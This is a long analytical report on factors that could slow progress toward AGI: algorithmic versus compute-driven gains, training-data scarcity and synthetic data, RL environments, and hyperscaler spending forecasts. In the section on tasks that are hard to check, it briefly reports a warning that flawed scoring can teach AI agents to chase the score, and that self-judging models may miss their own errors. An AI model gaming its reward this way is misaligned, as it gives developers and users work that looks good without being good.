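Unreliability gives businesses a good reason to wait. If a job requires 20 judgements and a model gets each one right 97% of the time, with independent errors, it will complete the whole job without a mistake only 54% of the time, so someone has to check everything. Even in software, one of the easiest fields to automate, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

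The comparison with electricity may not hold for AGI. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an AI that could do a remote worker's whole job could use the same email, documents and software as the person it replaced. It could also help a company reorganise. Hospitals, courts and banks would still need rules on who is responsible for the AI's mistakes, and changing those rules could take many years even if the AI was very capable.

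Slow adoption would delay the effects of AGI more than AGI itself. A lab could build AGI in 2040, and most hospitals might still use it only for paperwork in 2045. Slow adoption could still delay AGI indirectly, because labs need customers' money to pay for the next generation of chips.

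## How much progress comes from better methods and how much from more resources

If revenue from customers falls short, labs will buy fewer chips. How long that would delay AGI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from extra chips rather than better methods. Their effects are hard to separate, and estimates of the yearly gain from methods range from threefold to sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things.

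### From threefold to sixtyfold

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and others compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's performance from its compute, data and date, and treated improvement over time as progress in methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. Over the period, this requirement fell 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods accounted for 38% of the combined growth.

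The estimate covers only pretraining. Compute also grew over time in those years, so the effect of compute can easily be counted as the effect of time, or vice versa. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the total about tenfold.

Ho and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in December 2025 with the capability scale they had built from many benchmarks. They assumed that

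capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b is the quality of the methods. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone, which gives k. The researchers then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

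| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

A low k means that more compute yields little improvement, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Without it, their estimate would have been four- or fivefold.

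By their figures, the best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, and better methods alone would have supplied 0.3 of that, slightly over half. If more compute supplied the remaining 0.25, it must have grown 4.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in the largest training runs. But the split is very uncertain, and methods could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year.

The highest estimates measure how quickly later models catch up to existing capabilities with less compute. An analysis from December 2025 tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each score level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, with results for individual score levels ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall for the following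 year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

A critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drove the result. Many people believe that their developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so a later model could match them with far less compute without much real progress. When the analyst removed both, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought the method exaggerated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Even so, the critic expected somebody to match a leading Chinese model of September 2025 within a year, using about a thirteenth of its training compute.

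Catching up is easier than leading because followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs. The three- to sixfold estimates are therefore more relevant to when the first AGI arrives, while the 16- to 60-fold estimates are relevant to how soon other companies could build a cheap copy.

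### Methods that only pay off at scale

All these numbers are based on the assumption that better methods are separate from compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They removed improvements, such as a better activation function or optimiser, one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to match its original performance. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold, but the actual combined gain over an older design was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

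They then trained models of different sizes and found most of the missing gain in the switch from the LSTM, previously the usual design for language models, to the transformer. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023 implies a 352-fold advantage from the switch alone.

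A further 3.7-fold gain came from correcting the scaling law. The version accepted until 2022 allocated too much extra compute to larger models and too little to more data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes this as the one important setting that the field had got wrong. The resulting loss of efficiency grew with scale. Together, the switch to transformers and the corrected scaling law make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured logarithmically.

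So a lab that had stayed at small scale would have gained little from a decade of research. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. Many recent transformers use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow 63% a year as training runs get larger, but their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not grow, because they are about twice as efficient at every size.

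The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure rests on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho and his co-authors had looked for the same effect in their 2024 data and judged it negligible. Gundlach and colleagues still have the better evidence on this point, because they varied compute while holding the methods fixed, which isn't possible with historical data.

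*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show what scale-dependence could mean for automated research:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability is still 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the new methods. Capability increases to 10,000 only when T also rises to 100.

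But the same paper offers an explanation under which a compute shortage would do less harm. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could look for methods that work at the scale they had reached, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but small. He guesses that labs measure progress by comparing each new model with their own recent methods, after compute has grown only a few-fold. In his invented example, a lab trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. With the new methods but only the 2025 compute, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Labs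 could make the relevant comparison internally, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

Finding better methods also depends on scale, because an idea that helps only in large training runs will look unimpressive in a small test. A lab without compute to spare may discard it.

### What Anthropic disclosed

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the most direct recent evidence from inside a lab. In it, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published the pretraining loss of the company's models, in reply to OpenAI's proposal to use that measure as a shared limit. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better.

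According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the growth in ability over the past few years came from better methods. Most Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP, and he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in one training run. In March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10²⁶ FLOP and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025).

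Kaplan also compared loss with ability after all training, using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

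Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies measure loss on different text, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company. Within each company, models with almost the same loss have scores that differ by 10 to 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the OpenAI models in the table but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan attributes such gaps to large-scale reinforcement learning.

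Compute still mattered to the results in the table. Reinforcement learning uses a great deal of it, and models such as o3 use more each time they answer. Part of the apparent gain from methods came from moving compute to where it helped more. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. He objects only to treating the size of one training run as a measure of ability.

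Pretraining also still matters. The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models barely moved from mid-2024 to early 2025, but it had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.237 with Fable 5.2. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225 and scored 186.3 on the AECI, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Because Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better methods. Faster falls in loss also don't always bring equally faster gains in ability. METR found that since early 2026, the fall in OpenAI's loss has sped up much more than the rise in capability scores.

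OpenAI had already had to work around a shortage of compute when it developed GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and the company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered a way to improve the model with less compute. The shortage limited the size of the training run, but GPT-5 was still much better than GPT-4.5.

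### Did the new methods speed up progress?

If methods matter this much, progress should speed up after a major new one. Epoch AI looked for this in April 2026 using four measures: its own capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
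|---|---|
| Straight line | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and others |
| Piecewise line | A constant rate, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | A rate that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite on a finite date |

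A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly. The researchers therefore fitted each curve to the early data only, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. The reasoning split predicted best overall on every measure except WeirdML, where the single straight line did best.

WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in reinforcement learning. That may be why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, though the data include only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on other kinds of work, which matters for AGI because most jobs consist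 largely of such work.

The test also can't show what happens next. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split, but their projections for 2045 differ enormously. A single jump to a faster steady rate fits the data about as well as a rate that keeps rising.

The measures also may not confirm one another. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon may be a shared measurement error. The 2026 mathematics results make it hard to believe the whole acceleration is an error, but they come from the same narrow area.

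Assuming the speed-up is real, a new method was probably the main cause, since training compute had already been growing quickly for years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models gave the same benefit as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, a lab would need about 20 months to get that benefit from larger training runs. But labs began using more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions at about the same time, so this gain also depended on extra resources.

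### What a shortage of compute would slow

A one-off loss of chips would set an AI lab back less than most people expect. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so even losing a large share of its chips sets a lab back only a little. If effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, losing half its compute would set a lab back about three and a half months, and losing 90% would set it back about 11 months. This assumes that the lab's methods keep improving at the same rate, which would be doubtful after a 90% loss.

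A lasting fall in compute growth would be more serious. If AI spending grew only as fast as the economy from 2030, physical compute would grow 1.545-fold a year instead of 3.75-fold. Compute's contribution to progress would then fall to about a third of its present level, from 0.25 to 0.08 a year in Ho and colleagues' units. The total slowdown would also depend on how much progress in methods slowed along with compute growth.

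| What happens to methods | Pace of progress, compared with today | Progress from 2030 to 2045, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| They keep improving as fast as now | 69% | 10 |
| 88% of their gains depend on growing compute | 37% | 6 |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 33% | 5 |

The 88% share is Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the years to 2023, and it may be too high for a period in which researchers were looking for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute. The 69% is also uncertain, ranging from 45% to 94% across the estimates of what methods contribute. None of the rows accounts for AI systems speeding up the research.

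Most of the delay to AGI would come from having less compute for experiments and reinforcement learning. Limits on the size of a single training run would matter less, at least while labs can advance the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. Existing abilities would probably keep getting cheaper even in a severe compute shortage, because developers can copy them with small training runs on an existing model's outputs.

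## Whether there is enough data to train on

Extra compute improves a model only if the model has enough data to learn from. So far that data has mostly been text that people wrote and put online. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold a year. Whether a shortage of text would delay AGI depends on how much more developers can get out of the text they have, and on whether models can learn from data that people didn't write.

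### How many tokens a training run needs

The scaling law that researchers have used since 2022, the Chinchilla law, predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. E is the error that no model can remove, because the next word is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. Enlarging only the model does not shrink the third term, so the data has to grow along with the model.

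By the rules of thumb behind Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, training takes C = 6ND operations and works best at about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the first formula gives C = 6D²/20, or

D = √(20C/6)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 needs about 820 trillion. The larger run uses 2,000 times as much compute but needs only 45 times as much data, because the amount of data needed grows with the square root of compute.

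Two common practices raise these numbers. Many developers "overtrain", building a smaller model and training it on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Many also build sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. *Slowdown After 2028* cites measurements showing that a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that uses a thirty-second needs six times as many. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for its ordinary Llama 3.1 model, so a model that uses a thirty-second of its parameters may need 240 per active parameter.

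| Compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 (overtrained fivefold) | 240 (very sparse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 63 trillion |
| 8 × 10²⁶ (old trend for 2026) | 52 trillion | 115 trillion | 179 trillion |
| 2 × 10²⁹ (old trend for 2030) | 820 trillion | 1,830 trillion | 2,830 trillion |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese lab DeepSeek on its newest models, gives a real example. The larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, or over 670 per active parameter. The run took only about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the basic formula gives less than 6 trillion tokens for that much compute.

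### How much text there is

The standard estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024). They estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and that a token is about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

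Much of this text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. Developers can also train on good text several times, which the researchers counted as multiplying the supply by up to five. With these adjustments, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or about a year earlier if developers overtrain their models fivefold.

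No developer is known to have reached that point. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens in 2025, more than DeepSeek used a year later. Epoch AI found that datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, so published datasets have fallen well behind that trend. Good text may already be getting scarce, or developers may have found better uses for their compute. The leading American labs don't publish the size of their datasets, so it's hard to tell which.

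An effective stock of 300 trillion tokens is enough to train an ordinary model with up to 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but a very sparse model with only up to 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If training compute followed its old trend of growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would pass the lower limit in 2027 and the higher one in 2029. Labs that keep their training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP, as Anthropic did for most of its 2026 models, are far below both limits.

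In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates how a data shortage would affect progress. He assumes a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, more than any developer has confirmed, and finds enough data for it. His 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data as is available, and his 2031 model 15 times as much. He suggests that developers could handle the 2031 shortfall by making the model about four times bigger than it would otherwise be and training it on the same text four times. He expects the gain from 2028 to 2031 to be about two-thirds of the gain from 2026 to 2028, partly because compute would also be growing more slowly.

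Even if spending slowed, the supply of text wouldn't catch up with demand. If compute grew only 1.545-fold a year from 2030, it would increase about 680-fold by 2045, and the need for tokens would increase 26-fold. Web text, growing at 3% a year, would increase 1.6-fold over the same period.

### Using the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. A 2023 experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and others found that repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to about four passes, or epochs. Further passes helped until about the 16th and stopped helping at about the 40th, according to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026).

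Newer experiments show that the limit depends on the model. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of five sizes on web text and compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text. On the second pass, a token was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new one. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, on average, was about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

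which comes to five or six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. But when Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Frontier labs will be in that position if their models keep growing and the web doesn't.

Larger models need fewer passes because they memorise more easily. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a fourth term to the Chinchilla law to represent this. In its simplest form it is

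P × R × N/U

where R is the number of extra passes, U is the number of different tokens and P is a constant. They tested a more detailed version with 500 million tokens of text and a fixed compute budget. The ordinary Chinchilla law favoured ten passes with a 700-million-parameter model, and theirs favoured three passes with a 2.2-billion-parameter one. Their choice cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.4 to 17.7.

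Developers can also make memorising harder. One standard technique is weight decay, which keeps pulling a model's parameters toward zero. Setting it ten times higher than usual reduced the penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments by about 70%. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the usual weight decay and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match theirs. They could then train a single model, an eighth of the size, that kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

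If that saving held for the largest models, the same text would support a training run with 27 times as much compute, because compute grows with the square of data. That is more than two years of growth at fourfold a year. But Kim and colleagues worked with 200 million tokens, and none of the experiments since Muennighoff's used a model with many more than 2 billion parameters. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* also suspects that a dataset of many trillions of tokens already repeats the same ideas many times in different words, so extra passes would help less than they do in small experiments.

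### Images, video and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images were equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. They didn't think this was enough to prevent a shortage. A year later, Epoch AI was more optimistic. It said such data might increase the public supply tenfold or more, enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030.

The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much text a given amount of video can replace in training. The number of tokens in a video depends on how finely engineers divide it, and most frames repeat the one before. It's also unclear how much training on video would improve a model's legal or financial work. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which a model benefited somewhat from an even mix of text and another medium, but that is far from showing that video can replace text. Video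 seems likelier to help with what models do worst, such as interpreting pictures and predicting physical events.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens of private text. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because the need for data grows so quickly. It would also gravely violate users' privacy, and the text belongs to several companies that are unlikely to pool it.

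### What developers may legally use

Much of the best public text, including most books and journalism, is under copyright. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) describes the main rulings. In June 2025, two judges in California sided with AI companies that had trained models on books, although one of the judges said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from its competitor Westlaw to train a legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether fair use covers training generative AI is still unsettled. Authors and news publishers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

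The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims that it had downloaded books from pirate sites. The settlement received final approval in July 2026 and covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. If a typical book has 100,000 tokens, that is 3 cents a token. At that price, 18 trillion tokens would cost $540 billion.

Developers can get books lawfully for far less than $3,000 a copy, since the judge in Anthropic's case had accepted the company's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. The settlement therefore makes careless collection expensive but leaves books affordable. A ruling that training itself requires permission would be much more serious, because a developer can't negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages. Developers would probably turn to older text, licensed archives and data that models produce.

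### Data that models write

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day in early 2024. At that rate they would produce around 46 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek's dataset.

The best-known objection to training on model-generated text is model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and others trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that the output became narrower and less realistic. Each model's output contains slightly too few examples of rare things, so the next model trains on fewer of them and produces fewer still. After several rounds they disappear.

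Matthias Gerstgrasser and others replied in 2024 that this happens because each round's data replaces the previous data. If developers keep the human text and add the new text to it, the damage stays limited. In a simple mathematical case, replacing the data makes the added error grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so ten rounds produce ten times the error of one. When the data accumulates, the added error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round value (the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …). Real developers are closer to the second case because they can keep the old web text.

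A model can avoid collapse without improving. If it trains on its own unselected output, it mostly learns to produce what it would have produced anyway. New information has to come from somewhere else, usually from selecting the better outputs. Genewein and colleagues compare this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. AlphaZero searched ahead for a better move than its first guess, then trained itself to guess that move immediately, which made its next search better. Similarly, a language model can use a lot of compute on a hard question, and its developer can train the next model to give the best answer straight away.

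DeepSeek is selective about its training data. It filtered mass-produced machine-written pages out of its web data, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. But in the last stage of training, it used specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields to train the final model.

### Practice in training environments

Reinforcement learning uses the same principle. A developer builds an environment, which consists of a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. The model then generates its own data by attempting the task. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems to generate trillions of tokens of practice, which is roughly 100,000 tokens for each human one. This also takes compute, because the model has to write every attempt and the environment has to score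 it.

In 2025, Nesov doubted whether such practice teaches models anything new, partly because of a study from Tsinghua University. The study found that reinforcement learning made models better at solving problems on the first try, but that the original models solved more problems when given enough tries, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the test. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against that doubt, as are the gains that Anthropic and OpenAI made with almost no change in pretraining.

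Good environments are expensive because experts have to design the tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $100 an hour, $1 billion would buy 10 million hours of expert work, or about 5,000 people working full-time for a year. That sum is about a thousandth of what the world is spending on AI chips and data centres in 2026, so spending on environments could grow much further. Paying people to write ordinary training text would be far worse value. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

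### Where success is hard to check

Models can get plenty of practice only on tasks where a computer can check the result. If 10,000 copies of a model attempt ten-minute programming tasks around the clock, and a program tests their code, they produce 1.44 million scored attempts a day. If the task is instead to run a small company for a year, 10,000 attempts require 10,000 companies, and the scores arrive a year later. Even then, it is hard to tell from a single profit figure which of the year's thousands of decisions were good.

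Physical work has the same difficulty. Simulators can provide a lot of practice at walking or gripping, but Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take time and that nobody can simulate new organisms precisely over long periods. A model can learn from such experiments only after they have been run.

Developers can use a model to judge work that is quick to do but hard to check, such as writing a report. DeepSeek's staff write rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain, and the model scores its own attempts against them. DeepSeek trains the model's judging along with its other skills and reports that this needs very little human marking. However, a model that judges its own work may overlook its own mistakes. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Jared Kaplan's warning that flawed scoring can directly teach AI agents to chase the score.

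Skills that models practise on short tasks may carry over to long ones, in which case developers would need far fewer year-long examples. The evidence is mixed. Models now finish week-long programming tasks, but they did badly on the judgement-based tasks that METR added in November. Agents working in companies could eventually supply year-long examples, if customers agree to share them. Millions of agents could work in parallel, but a model that has to learn from the results of year-long projects can go through at most nineteen successive rounds before 2045.

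## Whether the money will keep coming

Developers who run short of human text can have their models practise in training environments instead, but this uses a lot of compute, so they have to spend more on chips. Discussions of whether they can afford it often mix up three amounts, the largest of which is thousands of times the smallest: what the big technology companies spend on data centres and equipment, what AI developers pay to use that equipment, and what one training run costs.

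### Capex, compute bills and training runs

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallies the companies' own reports. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports their free cash flow, which is the cash their businesses brought in minus what they spent on property and equipment.

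| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capex, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Some of this money isn't for AI, and other companies invest in AI too. To correct for both, Goldman Sachs subtracted what the American hyperscalers spent in 2022, before the boom, and added spending by private and foreign companies. Its estimate is $1.019 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment at $1 trillion in 2026*. Goldman is co-leading Anthropic's initial public offering, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so it has an interest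 in optimism about AI.

AI developers mostly rent their compute, so adding their bills to the hyperscalers' capex would count the same chips twice. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its own capex in those six months was only $482 million. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 as a whole.

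A single training run costs far less than a lab's total compute bill. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, each H100 chip performed about 1.45 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the rent of an H100 in spring 2026 at around $2 an hour. The run would then cost about $140 million, or under 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for half a year. A funding shortage would therefore mainly reduce experiments, reinforcement learning and service to customers. Labs could still afford training runs of the size that produced most of this year's Claude models.

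### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The companies have given only hints about their spending in 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, plans to go from $88 billion this year to $278 billion. Oracle, by contrast, expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

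Outside forecasts cover different groups of companies, and most of the forecasters have a stake in the boom. TrendForce, whose figures appear in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, sells research to the electronics industry. Nvidia, whose forecast appears on a German investor page, *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, supplies the chips. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reports Goldman's growth rates. The fund manager Vanguard, which holds shares in these companies for its clients, published the average of analysts' forecasts in *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

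| Forecast | Companies | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | Nine, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | none given |
| Nvidia | Five largest hyperscalers | none given | $1.3 trillion | none given |
| Goldman Sachs | Five largest hyperscalers | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Analysts' average | Hyperscalers | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

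All the forecasts that give a growth rate show it falling. Goldman expects the five companies' spending to grow by about 100% this year, 54% in 2027 and 12% in 2028. If compute per dollar keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, the new compute they buy would grow threefold this year, 2.3-fold next year and 1.7-fold in 2028. The analysts' average forecast then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If these forecasts are right, the slowdown that Todd and others expect around 2030 would begin two years early.

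Analysts have been poor at forecasting this boom, though. Their estimates of 2027 capex have risen by an average of 183% since they first made them, compared with a usual revision of 33%, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Analysts also tend to assume flat spending for years on which companies have given no guidance, so their flat forecast to 2030 is weak evidence of a plateau. Goldman's 12% deserves more weight because the companies have now spent all the cash they earn, which is a specific reason for growth to slow.

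### Where the cash comes from now

In June, Epoch AI reported that cash from operations at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown 23% a year since early 2023, while their cash payments for property and equipment had grown 70% a year. If both trends continued, these payments would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

The four companies in the first table had a combined free cash flow of about −$26 billion in that quarter. This excludes Oracle, whose free cash flow had turned negative earlier. Epoch AI had expected Alphabet's to turn negative in early 2027 and Meta's in the third quarter of that year, but both did so well before then.

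A single quarter's cash flow can be misleading. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's quarterly operating cash flow fell 13% from a year earlier mainly because of a $21 billion swing in items such as inventory and unpaid bills. Over nine months, operating cash flow rose 13%. All four companies are profitable, and their combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year before. They can keep spending, but if capex grows faster than their own cash, investors will have to fund the difference.

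Investors have supplied large sums so far. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares in one quarter, and stopped buying back its stock. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion from a share sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' AI-related bond issues will more than double this year to over $305 billion, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

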